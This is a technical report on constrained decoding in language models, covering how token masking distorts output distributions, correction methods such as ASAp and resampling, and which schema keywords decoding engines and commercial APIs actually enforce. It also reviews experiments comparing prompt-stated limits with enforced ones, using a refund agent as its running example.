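Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends with a 1, and it produced one about 90 percent of the time. They then added a grammar that permits any five-digit string starting with a 1, but only 00000 among those starting with a 0. With the mask, only 30 percent of the strings ended with a 1. Whenever the first digit was 0, the mask left 00000 as the only way to finish.

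### Feasible mass and the two distributions

Let P(w) be the probability that the unmasked model produces the output w, and let L be the set of permitted outputs. The feasible mass C is the probability that the unmasked model produces an output within the limit:

C = the sum of P(w) over all w in L

Exact conditioning gives the distribution Q, and masking gives the distribution M. For every permitted output w of n tokens, including the end token,

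Q(w) = P(w) / C

M(w) = P(w) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

and both are zero for every other output. Here αᵢ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step i, by which the decoder divides when it renormalises. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), who derive the second formula in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call αᵢ the feasible mass of the step. In this report, the term always refers to C, the feasible mass of the whole output.

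Exact conditioning divides the probability of every permitted output by the same number, which keeps their proportions unchanged, whereas masking divides each by a different number. In the refund example, the mask never blocks anything on the way to 20, so each α is 1 and the probability of 20 stays at 18 percent. After a 9, the only permitted token is the end token, which has a probability of 0.1, so the probability of 9 rises tenfold, from 8 to 80 percent. Masking thus raises by the largest factor the probability of outputs where it blocked the most probability along the way.

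The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For exact conditioning and the original model, it is

D(Q‖P) = the sum of Q(w) × ln(Q(w) / P(w)) over all w in L

Since Q(w) / P(w) equals 1/C for every permitted output, the logarithm is the same in every term. The probabilities Q(w) add up to 1, which leaves

D(Q‖P) = ln(1/C) = −ln C

For the refund agent, this is −ln 0.28, or about 1.27. It would be zero if the model always kept to the limit without masking, and it grows by about 0.69 each time the probability of doing so halves.

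No method that enforces the limit can have a smaller divergence. Park and colleagues show that for any distribution R that produces only permitted outputs,

D(R‖P) = D(R‖Q) − ln C

A divergence is never negative, so −ln C is the minimum, and exact conditioning reaches it. For masking, Reddy and colleagues show that D(M‖P) is the sum of ln(1/αᵢ) over all steps, averaged over masked outputs. In the refund example, only the 9 contributes, so D(M‖P) is 0.8 × ln 10, or about 1.84. Of this, 1.27 is unavoidable for any method that keeps to the limit, and the remaining 0.57 comes from masking.

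Reddy and colleagues and *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) both prove that masking makes the smallest possible change at each step. These changes don't add up to the smallest change overall, because the mask checks only whether a token can lead to a permitted output, not how likely the model is to produce one after that token.

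*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls this likelihood the future validity of a token. In the refund example, it is 1 for a first digit of 2, since the model always stays within the limit after a 2, and 0.1 for a 9. To condition exactly, the decoder would multiply each token's probability by its future validity before renormalising. This gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the 2 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the 9, or 71.4 and 28.6 percent after renormalisation. Masking and exact conditioning agree at a step only if all permitted tokens have the same future validity.

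A low feasible mass doesn't always mean that masking distorts the result. Suppose a model begins with "Sure, here is the JSON" 99 percent of the time and with a bracket the other 1 percent, and always writes valid JSON after the bracket. Its feasible mass is 0.01, yet masking agrees exactly with conditioning, because the bracket is the only permitted first token. Ye and colleagues call the bias universal, but their theorem states only that for any feasible mass C, some model and some list exist for which the divergence between the masked and conditional distributions is at least on the order of ln(1/C).

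Nie and colleagues measured the difference between masking and exact conditioning for Qwen3-8B using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. For sets of 3 to 24 permitted JSON texts, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For strings of balanced brackets, it was 0.996, so the two methods produced almost entirely different strings. The bracket test is extreme, since the unmasked model produced a permitted string only about once in ten million attempts.

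### Corrections and their cost

The simplest way to condition exactly is rejection sampling, in which a program generates unmasked outputs until one is within the limit. A harness does this when it discards an over-limit tool call and samples again with the same prompt. Rejection sampling needs 1/C attempts on average, about 3.6 for the refund agent and about ten million for the brackets.

When the list is short, the shop can use a method that takes less compute. It can have the model compute the probability of each permitted action or amount, then choose among them in proportion to those probabilities. This method is exact, and it is practical for three actions or 50 amounts. Ye and colleagues consider it impractical for large lists, and some of theirs have over five million entries.

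Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and uses each attempt to correct later ones. Whenever the mask blocks tokens, the program records how much probability they had and lowers its estimate of how likely the text before them is to lead to a valid output. In the refund example, the first attempt will probably end with 9. The program then records that 90 percent of the probability after a 9 was forbidden, so on the next attempt it multiplies the 9's probability by 0.1, which already gives the exact distribution.

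ASAp needs far more attempts for longer outputs. Park and colleagues prove that it eventually approaches the exact distribution, but on some of their programming tasks the divergence had barely improved after 2,000 samples. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025) explain in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that ASAp has to encounter each error before it can correct for it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with length. Their method needs fewer attempts but leaves some distortion in the distribution.

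Ye and colleagues correct the distortion by resampling. Their program generates a masked output, multiplies the αs along the way, and accepts the output with a probability equal to their product. It accepts every 20 or 2 but only one in ten of the 9s, which restores the correct proportions. This takes 1/C attempts on average, the same as rejection sampling, but every attempt produces a permitted output. After a fixed number of rejections, the program can generate one more batch and pick an output from it, weighting each by the product of its αs. The result is then only approximately correct, but the program never runs indefinitely.

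Calculating future validity directly would avoid the repeated attempts, but Nie and colleagues prove that for general context-free grammars this is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known fast solution. The calculation is feasible for small or simple sets of outputs. In another of their bracket experiments, an exact calculation reduced the total variation distance from 0.418 to 0.014. A fast estimate that looks only one token ahead reduced it to 0.359, and can make the distortion worse for some JSON schemas.

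For this calculation, Dang and colleagues replace the language model with a hidden Markov model, an older and simpler kind of text model, which they train to imitate the language model's output. If the limit is written as a finite automaton, a program can compute exactly how likely the simpler model is to reach a permitted end from any point. The decoder uses these probabilities to favour promising tokens. It also generates several candidate outputs in parallel and repeatedly replaces poor ones with copies of better ones. With 16 candidates, accuracy on tool calls rose by about two percentage points. Generation takes 3 to 10 times as long as without a mask, and training the simpler model takes a few hours on a graphics processor.

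*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a faster correction. An engine that computes masks already tracks the text's position in the grammar, and a small add-on program uses that position to estimate how the probabilities should change. On average, this reduced the divergence to between a quarter and a fifth of its value under ordinary masking. It took at most 1.25 times as long as ordinary masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long in the same tests.

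Reddy and colleagues instead have the model write a draft without a mask, then repeat the task with the draft in the prompt and a mask on the final output. The draft makes the model more likely to choose permitted tokens, so the mask changes fewer of its choices. This method requires generating more text, although a smaller model can do the second step. On school maths problems, the draft raised the share of valid and correct answers from 15.2 to 39.0 percent for a model with one billion parameters.

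It is less clear that the draft helps for the reason Reddy and colleagues give, which is that it raises the probability of permitted tokens. In one of their examples, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and may write only a JSON object with the answer. With masking alone it writes 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step. With a draft it writes the correct answer, 14. The format left the model no room to finish the calculation, and exact conditioning on the same format would not have provided any.

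Drafting also might not fix the refund example. If the agent's draft concludes that the customer should get 90 dollars, the agent will be even more likely to start the amount with a 9, and the mask will still block the 0. A draft would help if it accounted for the cap and settled on 50 dollars or an escalation.

Matching the model's own probabilities more closely doesn't guarantee better answers. On two kinds of programming task, Park and colleagues found that ASAp produced correct programs 38 percent more often than masking on one and 73 percent less often on the other. A correction restores the model's relative probabilities among the permitted outputs, and the most probable of those outputs may be wrong.

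### Tokens that don't match the rule's symbols

Programmers write rules for characters or grammar symbols, such as numbers and brackets, but models generate tokens. A single token can take the automaton through several states. From the start state, the token "50" passes through state B to state C, so the mask permits it. The 7 in the token "75" leads to state C, which allows no further digit, so the mask blocks the whole token.

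Tokens can also cross the boundary between two symbols. In JSON, for example, a closing quotation mark often comes just before the bracket that closes the object, and many tokenizers have one token for the pair. An engine that matches each token to a single symbol will block this token and force the model to write the two characters separately. The text looks the same, but it was rarely split that way in the model's training. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) avoids the problem by working out beforehand which sequences of symbols each token can produce. The paper also reports that other tools often crashed or produced incorrect outputs, programming errors that a proof about the algorithm doesn't rule out.

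Even a seemingly harmless choice of which tokens to permit can change a model's answer. Many tokenizers have one token for "3" and another for "3" with a space before it. A mask that permits only digits with the space and a mask that permits only digits without it are both sound, and a reader could not tell their outputs apart. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate the similarity of "train" and "underground" from 1 to 5. They used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, and the two masks produced different ratings. In tests with eight models, tokens with a leading space generally improved the ratings by 5 to 10 percent, though the two Phi models didn't benefit.

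### What a mask cannot express

A mask permits some texts and forbids the rest. Whether a customer deserves a refund depends on facts outside the text, such as whether the parcel arrived. The tool call for a 20-dollar refund is the same text whether the customer is honest or not, so the mask has to permit it in both cases or in neither.

A mask also can't enforce a total that its rule does not record, such as the number of refunds issued today. But the harness can keep the count and, after the third refund, load a different rule that leaves "refund" out of the list of actions.

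Some limits can be encoded in an automaton but make it very large. To keep a refund below a price quoted earlier in the same message, the automaton has to store the price, which takes separate states for each possible price. Ahmed and colleagues note that the number of states grows exponentially for some rules, and they use a more compact structure called a constraint circuit instead.

A maximum length is easier to express because the automaton only has to count, so a mask could enforce the limits that models sometimes exceed when a prompt states them. But once the text reaches a 200-word limit, for example, the mask permits only the end token, even in the middle of a sentence. Text cut off this way would comply with the limit but be useless to the reader. A minimum length is just as easy to enforce, since the mask can block the end token until the text is long enough, but the mask can't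 make the added text worth reading.

The order of the fields matters too. If the refund agent has to write its action before the amount, it has already committed to "refund" when the mask blocks 90, and it can no longer escalate the complaint. The shop could permit "over limit" in the amount field, tell the model in the prompt to use it for larger claims, and have the harness send those cases to a colleague. The model could then report that 50 dollars isn't enough, although it could still write 9 instead.

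## What decoding engines and commercial interfaces enforce

Constrained decoding guarantees that output follows a rule only if the engine, the software that computes the mask, applies the whole rule. JSON Schema, the standard schema language, has dozens of keywords, and engines typically support only some of them. If a schema uses an unsupported keyword, the engine can reject the schema, which is inconvenient but safe, or accept it and ignore that part. If the engine silently ignores the cap on refunds, the shop may find out only when a 75-dollar refund goes through.

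### Ten thousand real schemas

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 schemas from real software, including function calls, web services and configuration files. They tested four free engines (Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar), in versions from late 2024, and the commercial interfaces of OpenAI and Google's Gemini. They define coverage in three ways:

- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that the engine processes without rejecting them or crashing.
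- Empirical coverage is the share of schemas for which the model, with the mask on, produced a valid output.
- True coverage is the share of schemas for which the mask permits exactly the outputs that the schema permits, so that it is both sound and complete. Nobody can measure this by testing, because a schema can permit infinitely many outputs.

The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, both counted in schemas, with one output per schema. The free engines ran with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, whose prompt contained the schema and two examples. An engine failed on a schema if either compiling it or generating the output took more than 40 seconds.

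The table gives declared and empirical coverage for two of the collections. The hard schemas come from GitHub and have 100 to 500 fields each.

| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Hard schemas: accepted | Hard schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
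| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported |

The refund agent's schema would resemble the function calls, where the engines differ little. On the hard schemas, OpenAI rejected 91 percent but produced valid output for all the others. The free engines accepted far more schemas but failed on 31 to 94 percent of those they accepted. Most of Outlines' failures were timeouts, because it often took 40 seconds to 10 minutes to process common features such as lists of permitted values.

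A valid output doesn't prove that the mask enforced the schema, since the model may have followed the schema without the mask, as it did for 90 percent of the function calls. A stronger model would therefore raise every engine's empirical coverage even if the engines stayed the same. OpenAI and Gemini ran their own, larger models, so their shares of valid output aren't comparable with those of the free engines.

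Generation with a mask can be faster or slower than without one, depending on the engine. When a schema permits only one continuation, such as the name of the next field, Guidance inserts it without running the model. In the speed tests, Guidance took 40 to 62 percent as long per token as generation without a mask, while llama.cpp took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long and Outlines two to three times as long.

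### Enforcing too much or too little

Geng and colleagues also tested the free engines without a model, using the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs each schema with examples of valid and invalid data. They fed these examples to each engine token by token and recorded whether the mask would have allowed them. The tests fall into 43 groups, most of which cover one keyword. The table gives the number of groups in which each kind of failure occurred at least once, and the number in which the engine passed every test.

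| Engine | Rejected a schema | Blocked valid data | Allowed invalid data | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 | 13 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar rarely rejected a schema, but it allowed invalid data in 38 of the 43 groups. Geng and colleagues consider it legitimate for an engine to leave part of a schema to the model if the engine's developers are open about this. Leaving a cap on refunds to the model would be a bad choice, because the developer using the engine would believe that the mask enforces the cap.

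One failed test is enough to put a group in the table, so these counts are not failure rates. There is also a conflict of interest, because the benchmark's code is published under the Guidance project's account and Guidance came first on most measures. The llama.cpp results cover only how llama.cpp translates schemas into grammars, because the researchers used XGrammar's software to check the examples.

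Geng and colleagues also listed each engine's supported keywords from its documentation. All six engines supported lists of permitted values. Guidance, llama.cpp and XGrammar supported a minimum and maximum for whole numbers, but only Guidance supported them for decimals, which a shop would need to limit refunds written as 19.99. OpenAI and Gemini did not support limits on either kind of number at the time.

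Nobody seems to have published a retest of these engines' coverage in 2026. Newer work has concentrated on speed. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to XGrammar that can switch rules partway through a reply, for example when an agent moves from ordinary text to a tool call. The new engine also reuses compiled parts of one schema for another. The paper reports that it compiles schemas over six times faster than earlier engines, but a faster engine can still allow invalid data. A developer can check for invalid data with little effort by repeating the token-by-token test with a few forbidden outputs, such as a refund of 75 dollars.

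### What the commercial interfaces support

OpenAI and Google have both added keywords since the benchmark, so its results for them are out of date. The table summarises their current documentation and Anthropic's.

| Rule in the schema | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted values | Supported | Supported, except for capitalisation | Supported for text only |
| Minimum and maximum of a number | Supported | Rejected | Supported |
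| Number of items in an array | Supported | Rejected, except a minimum of 0 or 1 | Supported |
| Length of a text | Not on the list of supported keywords | Rejected | Ignored |

OpenAI returns an error if a developer turns on strict mode and sends an unsupported schema. The interface supports patterns (regular expressions), so a developer can probably cap the length of a text with a pattern that limits the number of characters. For models that a customer has fine-tuned, OpenAI doesn't support patterns, number ranges or array lengths. A shop that fine-tuned a model on its old complaints couldn't use the schema to enforce its minimum and maximum refund.

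**Anthropic** enforces schemas by constrained decoding and returns an error for keywords it doesn't support, including some that limit numbers, text lengths and arrays. AWS documents the same restrictions for its own service. Anthropic's Java software rejects a schema with a numerical maximum before sending it, while the Python software rewrites the schema. According to dottxt, which sells a competing engine, the Python software removes the unsupported limits, adds them as text to the field descriptions, and checks the reply afterwards. A maximum of 50 dollars that the programmer wrote as a formal rule then becomes a prompt-based limit with a check after generation.

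**Google.** *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for `minimum` and `maximum`. Google Cloud's *Structured output* also lists them, along with array lengths, but adds that the service ignores any field it doesn't support. Ignoring unsupported fields is the riskiest of the three policies, because a misspelt or unsupported limit produces no error. Google's promise that the reply will match the schema doesn't establish whether the decoder enforces every supported keyword. Google's own Gemini API examples validate the reply after receiving it, and a shop should do the same.

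All of this comes from the vendors' own descriptions. No one seems to have independently tested the newer keywords, so "supported" in the table means only that the vendor claims to apply the rule.

### When a reply can still break the schema

OpenAI and Anthropic both document cases in which a reply doesn't match a supported schema. The model may refuse a request for safety reasons. OpenAI reports the refusal in a separate field, which the harness can check. Anthropic lets the refusal text override the schema and still returns the status code for a successful request, so the harness has to check the stated reason for stopping. A reply can also reach the maximum number of tokens before it is complete, which the formal argument doesn't rule out either.

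OpenAI's older JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but no particular schema, has an extreme version of this problem. If the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may write whitespace until it runs out of tokens. JSON allows whitespace, so a mask doesn't block it.

More surprisingly, Anthropic doesn't guarantee capitalisation. If the permitted values include "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3", with no error or warning. The mask can therefore allow an invalid value even for a supported keyword. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalisation when they compare values and to avoid values that differ only in their capitals.

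OpenAI also warns that the model may invent content to fill the schema when the input is unrelated to it. If a customer of the refund shop only asks about opening hours, the agent must still choose a refund, an exchange or an escalation. Its answer is likely to fit the schema but be wrong unless the shop adds a fourth option or tells the agent to escalate such messages.

### OpenAI's launch figures

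OpenAI launched Structured Outputs in August 2024. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that the new GPT-4o model scored 100 percent on the company's own tests of complex schemas, while a GPT-4 model from 2023 scored under 40 percent. The tests measured whether replies matched the schema, not whether their content was correct.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of constrained decoding either, because OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand complicated schemas, and the two models differ in other ways. The score also can't cover schemas that the interface rejected. Willison noted at the time, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, that the launch version supported only part of JSON Schema. Geng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. OpenAI's interface accepted few of the harder schemas, though its output complied with nearly every schema it accepted.

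### Logit bias

Some interfaces accept no schema but let the customer set a logit bias, a fixed number that the provider adds to a token's score at every step. If u_i is the score of token i and b_i is its bias, the softmax formula uses u_i + b_i instead of u_i. A bias of −100 multiplies exp(u_i) by about 4 × 10^−44, which effectively rules the token out.

This works well for single-token answers. The shop could number its three actions, give the tokens "1", "2" and "3" a bias of +100, and limit the reply to one token. The model would then almost certainly choose one of the three.

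A fixed bias can't enforce a rule that permits a token at one step and forbids it at another. Suppose again that the model writes amounts one digit at a time. The decoder has to permit a 0 after a 5, because 50 dollars is within the limit, but block it after a 7. The bias on the 0 is the same in both cases, so it can't block 70 without also blocking 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Bans on words have a similar problem, because a token in a forbidden word is often part of permitted words too.

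The shop could get around this by requesting one token at a time and sending a new bias with each request. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (Geng, Döner and colleagues, 2024) points out that such methods can need an excessive number of requests. It proposes that the commercial model write a draft without a mask, and that a small open model on the customer's own machine rewrite it with one. On the task of writing out the grammatical structure of sentences, this raised GPT-4's share of valid outputs from 86.0 to 92.5 percent. Most of the outputs that still failed left out words of the sentence, which the paper's simplified grammar didn't check for.

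### The refund agent's three limits

The table shows how the shop could set each limit today, assuming that the interfaces work as documented.

| Limit | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 dollars | Minimum and maximum | List of the whole numbers from 1 to 50 | Minimum and maximum |
| Refund, exchange or escalate | List of three words | List of three words | List of three words |
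| Three refunds a day | Not enforced | Not enforced | Not enforced |

The amount applies only if the action is a refund. All three support the keyword "anyOf", which lets the shop describe either a refund with an amount, or an exchange or escalation without one. OpenAI doesn't allow "anyOf" at the top level of a schema, so the shop would have to put it inside a field.

Refunds in cents are harder to limit with Anthropic, because a list of 5,000 amounts might make the schema too complex to compile, and Anthropic rejects such schemas. A text field with the pattern `^[1-4]?[0-9]\.[0-9][0-9]$` would be more compact and would permit amounts from 0.00 to 49.99, which is close to the intended limit. With OpenAI, the shop can set a numerical maximum, so it doesn't need the list, which would exceed the maximum of 1,000 permitted values per schema.

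No interface enforces the daily limit, so the harness has to count refunds and switch to a schema without the refund option after the third. Anthropic has to compile the new schema, so the first request that uses it takes longer. Anthropic keeps the compiled version for 24 hours after its last use, so a shop that reaches its limit at about the same time every day might have to wait for it to compile again.

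## Experiments comparing prompts with constrained decoding

A model that stays within a limit under a mask might have done so with a prompt alone. To find out what the mask adds, an experimenter has to test the same model on the same limit, once with only a prompt and once with a mask. The experiments below do this, but several also change the prompt, the scoring or the set of models, which makes their results harder to interpret.

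### A list of forbidden words

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using certain related words, and the other players guess it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B, describe the target words on 194 Italian cards in at most 30 words each. They tested GPT-OSS-20B both with and without reasoning, and used greedy decoding throughout.

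Candussio and colleagues used one version of the prompt that didn't mention the forbidden words and another that listed them and told the model not to use them or any word with the same root. They also enforced the ban during decoding in two ways.

With a fixed mask, a program reduces each forbidden word to its stem before the model starts writing. It then blocks every token that could begin a stem or that starts with one, for the whole description. This includes short fragments, so the model can't assemble a forbidden word from pieces, as a model in *CHERRY* did with Korean characters. The mask blocked 469 of Gemma's 262,145 tokens on an average card. But one card banned the phrase "per la miseria", and the program treated "per" and "la", the Italian words for "for" and "the", as forbidden. It blocked 2,171 tokens on that card, including common prepositions and articles.

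With backtracking, a program checks each word only after the model has finished it, comparing the word's stem with the forbidden stems. If the stem matches one of them, the decoder deletes the word, blocks its first token at that position and lets the model continue from there. This avoids blocking harmless words that share a few letters with a forbidden one, but the model may need more than one attempt at some words.

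The table shows the share of descriptions that contained no forbidden word, no related word and not the target word itself.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Fixed mask | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

Constrained decoding did better than the prompt for Gemma and for GPT-OSS without reasoning, but worse for GPT-OSS with reasoning. Separating the two kinds of failure shows why. In each cell of the next table, the first figure is the share of descriptions with a forbidden or related word, and the second is the share that gave away the target word.

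| Method | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the prompt | 7.2% / 1.5% | 24.7% / 3.1% | 1.5% / 2.1% |
| Fixed mask | 0% / 1.5% | 0% / 17.5% | 0% / 7.7% |
| Backtracking | 0% / 3.6% | 0.5% / 17.5% | 1.5% / 12.4% |

The fixed mask eliminated forbidden words in all three cases, and nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that leaked the target word. Neither the prompt nor the decoders banned that word, so these descriptions kept to the stated limit but still lost the game. Adding the target word to the mask would presumably have prevented most of the leaks.

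Masking can make leaks more likely because it shifts probability from the forbidden words to the remaining ones, and the target word is often among the most probable of these. A prompt that lists the forbidden words also hints at what kind of game the model is playing, which a mask can't do. Without any ban, GPT-OSS without reasoning leaked the target on 12.9 percent of cards. The prompt reduced this to 3.1 percent, while both decoders raised it to 17.5 percent.

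Candussio and colleagues don't say whether the prompt also included the ban when they enforced it during decoding. The high leak rates suggest it didn't. If so, the experiment compares a model whose prompt includes the ban with one whose prompt doesn't, and leaves out the combination of prompt and enforcement that a careful developer would use.

Human players avoided forbidden and related words in 97.5 percent of 40 descriptions they had time to write carefully, but in only 82.1 percent of 39 spontaneous ones. GPT-OSS with reasoning and a prompt was therefore about as reliable as a person writing carefully.

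People guessed the target from 38 percent of the descriptions written with constrained decoding and 23 percent of those written with a prompt. Some of this advantage may come from descriptions that contained the answer. About 6 percent of the constrained descriptions switched to another language, which a mask built from Italian stems does little to prevent.

### Invented addresses and arguments

ToolDec, an early demonstration of constrained decoding for tool calls in 2023, eliminated syntax errors by using a finite automaton to keep each call within the tool's syntax. Calls to web services are harder because the model has to write code with the right address, request type and arguments, and the arguments can go in several places.

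Maninger and colleagues tested 24 open models on 395 generated tasks for four web services and 28 tasks taken from real code. In one setup, the model wrote the whole call. In the other, the code already contained the address, and the model supplied only the arguments. To state the limit in the prompt, they used a search program that added five relevant pages of the service's specification.

| What the model invented | Neither method | Specification in the prompt | Mask |
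|---|---|---|---|
| Address or request type, generated tasks | 31% | 82% fewer | 0% |
| Address or request type, real code | 29% | 10% fewer | 0% |
| Arguments, generated tasks | 39% | 60% fewer | 0% |
| Arguments, real code | 20% | 51% fewer | 0% |

The prompt removed most of the invented elements in the generated tasks but few of the invented addresses in real code, though 28 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. The search program included the right page for 95.2 percent of tasks, so the models made most of the remaining errors even though they had the correct address.

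Code written with the mask was less likely to run. When models wrote the whole call, 92 percent of programs ran without either method and 81 percent ran with the mask. But these averages exclude any model that produced no working programs. Most of the Qwen and Llama models produced working programs with the mask but none without either method, so they count towards the 81 percent but not the 92 percent. The mask's effect on a given model could therefore be smaller or larger than 11 points.

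Most of the engineering effort went into writing the rules. Maninger and colleagues wrote a program that translates each service's specification into regular expressions, and they checked the results with 125 examples of permitted and forbidden code. They found that even small gaps in the rules, such as in the treatment of an escaped quotation mark, let models produce forbidden code. The rules also block some correct code because they permit only one way of writing a call.

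### Models that ignore the requested format

Masks make the most difference when a model can do the task but almost never produces output in the required form. In *Lot Machine Multimodal Lot Extraction from Auction Catalogs*, Zinnen, Mund and colleagues (2026) had models read 152 scanned pages of old German auction catalogues and fill in a JSON record with 13 fields for each item. They ran two of the models on a single graphics card, quantized to save memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. With only a prompt, these two never produced valid JSON. With the schema enforced, the better of them, a Qwen model, scored 0.72 for similarity to hand-checked records, where 1 is a perfect match.

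The larger services could do the task with a prompt alone. Enforcing the schema raised the similarity score from 0.72 to 0.75 for Gemini Flash and from 0.74 to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B, and lowered it from 0.71 to 0.69 for InternVL3.5. The scores measure similarity rather than compliance, and they cover only items that the scoring program could match to the hand-checked records, so they may leave out pages for which the model's reply was unreadable. The researchers also removed the schema from the prompt when they enforced it, so the prompts differed too.

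Model size doesn't explain why prompting worked for some models and not for others. The local Qwen model failed with 35 billion parameters, while a prompt was enough for InternVL3.5, which has 30 billion. Both use about 3 billion parameters for each token. Quantization or the local software may have caused Qwen's failures. Since none of its replies were valid, the cause may also have been a single systematic error, such as the code fences around Claude Haiku 4.5's replies in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*. One line of code can remove a code fence, so an error like that wouldn't require a mask.

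In *TreeCoder*, Princis, Sharma and David (2026) told models to write Python code and nothing else. Mistral 7B and two 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, the second a reasoning model, almost never complied. The researchers then used constrained decoding to make the output start with "def", the keyword that opens a Python function, and contain no capital letters after the first line. For the reasoning model, these constraints applied only after the reasoning had ended. Under them, Mistral 7B solved 34 percent of the programming tasks, the first DeepSeek model 40 percent and the reasoning model 55 percent.

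The capital-letter rule works because explanations usually contain capitals and short functions often don't, but it is crude because it also blocks every program that uses Python's `True`, `False` or `None`. Checking only for valid Python syntax didn't help Mistral, because the check typically didn't fail until the model had begun an explanation, and by then it was hard to recover.

TreeCoder saves time by checking only a few candidate tokens at each step instead of the whole vocabulary. The models gave "def" such a low probability that it might not be among the candidates, so Princis and colleagues added it by hand. An engine that masks the whole vocabulary doesn't need this workaround, because it finds a permitted token however low its probability.

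In Maninger and colleagues' test, most of the Qwen and Llama models could not continue the code validly without a mask, even when the prompt included the specification. With the mask, their programs ran about as often as those of the other models.

### Rules that prompts enforce least

Princis and colleagues also measured how often CodeLlama 7B broke each of seven rules about its code when only the prompt contained them.

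| Rule | Share of programs that broke it |
|---|---|
| Pass the tests supplied | 55.6% |
| Run without errors | 39.6% |
| Use correct types and syntax | 25.9% |
| Contain no explanations | 12.9% |
| Contain no comments | 4.1% |
| Use correct syntax | 2.4% |
| Use the right function name and number of arguments | 1.9% |

Princis and colleagues take these figures as evidence that models ignore many instructions and that developers should enforce rules during decoding. The results only partly support this, because the model most often broke rules about what the program does when run, and no mask can enforce those token by token. TreeCoder has to wait for the finished program, run it, and search for another if it fails. Passing the tests is also more like answering correctly than staying within a limit.

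A decoder can easily check the rules on comments, syntax and the function's name while the model writes. CodeLlama already followed each of these in over 95 percent of programs, so enforcing any one of them could raise its compliance by less than 5 percentage points. The ban on explanations lies in between. CodeLlama broke it in 12.9 percent of programs, while Mistral and DeepSeek broke it almost every time, so enforcing it could help those two models far more.

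### Random sampling

Most of these experiments used greedy decoding, which makes prompts look more reliable than they are in a system that samples tokens at random. The clearest test of this effect used diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill in several positions at each step instead of writing from left to right.

An ordinary mask doesn't work for diffusion language models, because tokens that are each permitted can be invalid together. Suppose the rule permits only numbers and there are two blanks. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so the mask must allow a full stop in either position, but a model that fills both at once may write "..". Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, solve this by representing the rule as a finite automaton, computing which combinations of tokens it permits,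 and sampling among them in proportion to their probability. This method conditions exactly on the rule at each step, but not over the finished text as a whole.

The experiments compared greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 1 on two open models. All outputs stayed within the limit when it was enforced. The table gives the share that did so without enforcement.

| Task | Dream 7B, greedy → random | LLaDA 8B, greedy → random |
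|---|---|---|
| Tool calls in JSON | 86.7% → 31.2% | 89.5% → 84.7% |
| The same calls in Python | 36.0% → 4.4% | 74.5% → 68.3% |
| Database queries | 72.2% → 19.3% | 73.5% → 69.1% |
| Small sudokus (layout and given numbers only) | 38.0% → 7.6% | 20.7% → 19.8% |

Random sampling lowers compliance because a single unlikely token can make a whole tool call invalid, and each call contains many tokens. But it lowered Dream's compliance far more than LLaDA's. One probable reason is how the models select which newly filled positions to keep. Dream keeps the positions where its probability distribution was most concentrated before sampling, even if the sampled token was unlikely. LLaDA keeps the positions where the sampled token has the highest probability, so it tends to discard unlikely tokens and sample those positions again.

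The format mattered as much as the temperature. Dream complied with the schema in 86.7 percent of its JSON calls but only 36.0 percent of its Python calls, although the calls had the same content. When Dang and Ermon enforced the format, the share of correct calls was nearly the same in JSON and Python, so the extra failures in Python were evidently errors of format rather than content.

An ordinary model that samples at random can also draw an unlikely token, and it can't undo it. The loss of compliance will depend on the model, and these two results are too different to suggest a typical figure. A team that can't use constrained decoding should at least set a low temperature for tool calls, which is free.

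### Reasoning budgets and hard caps

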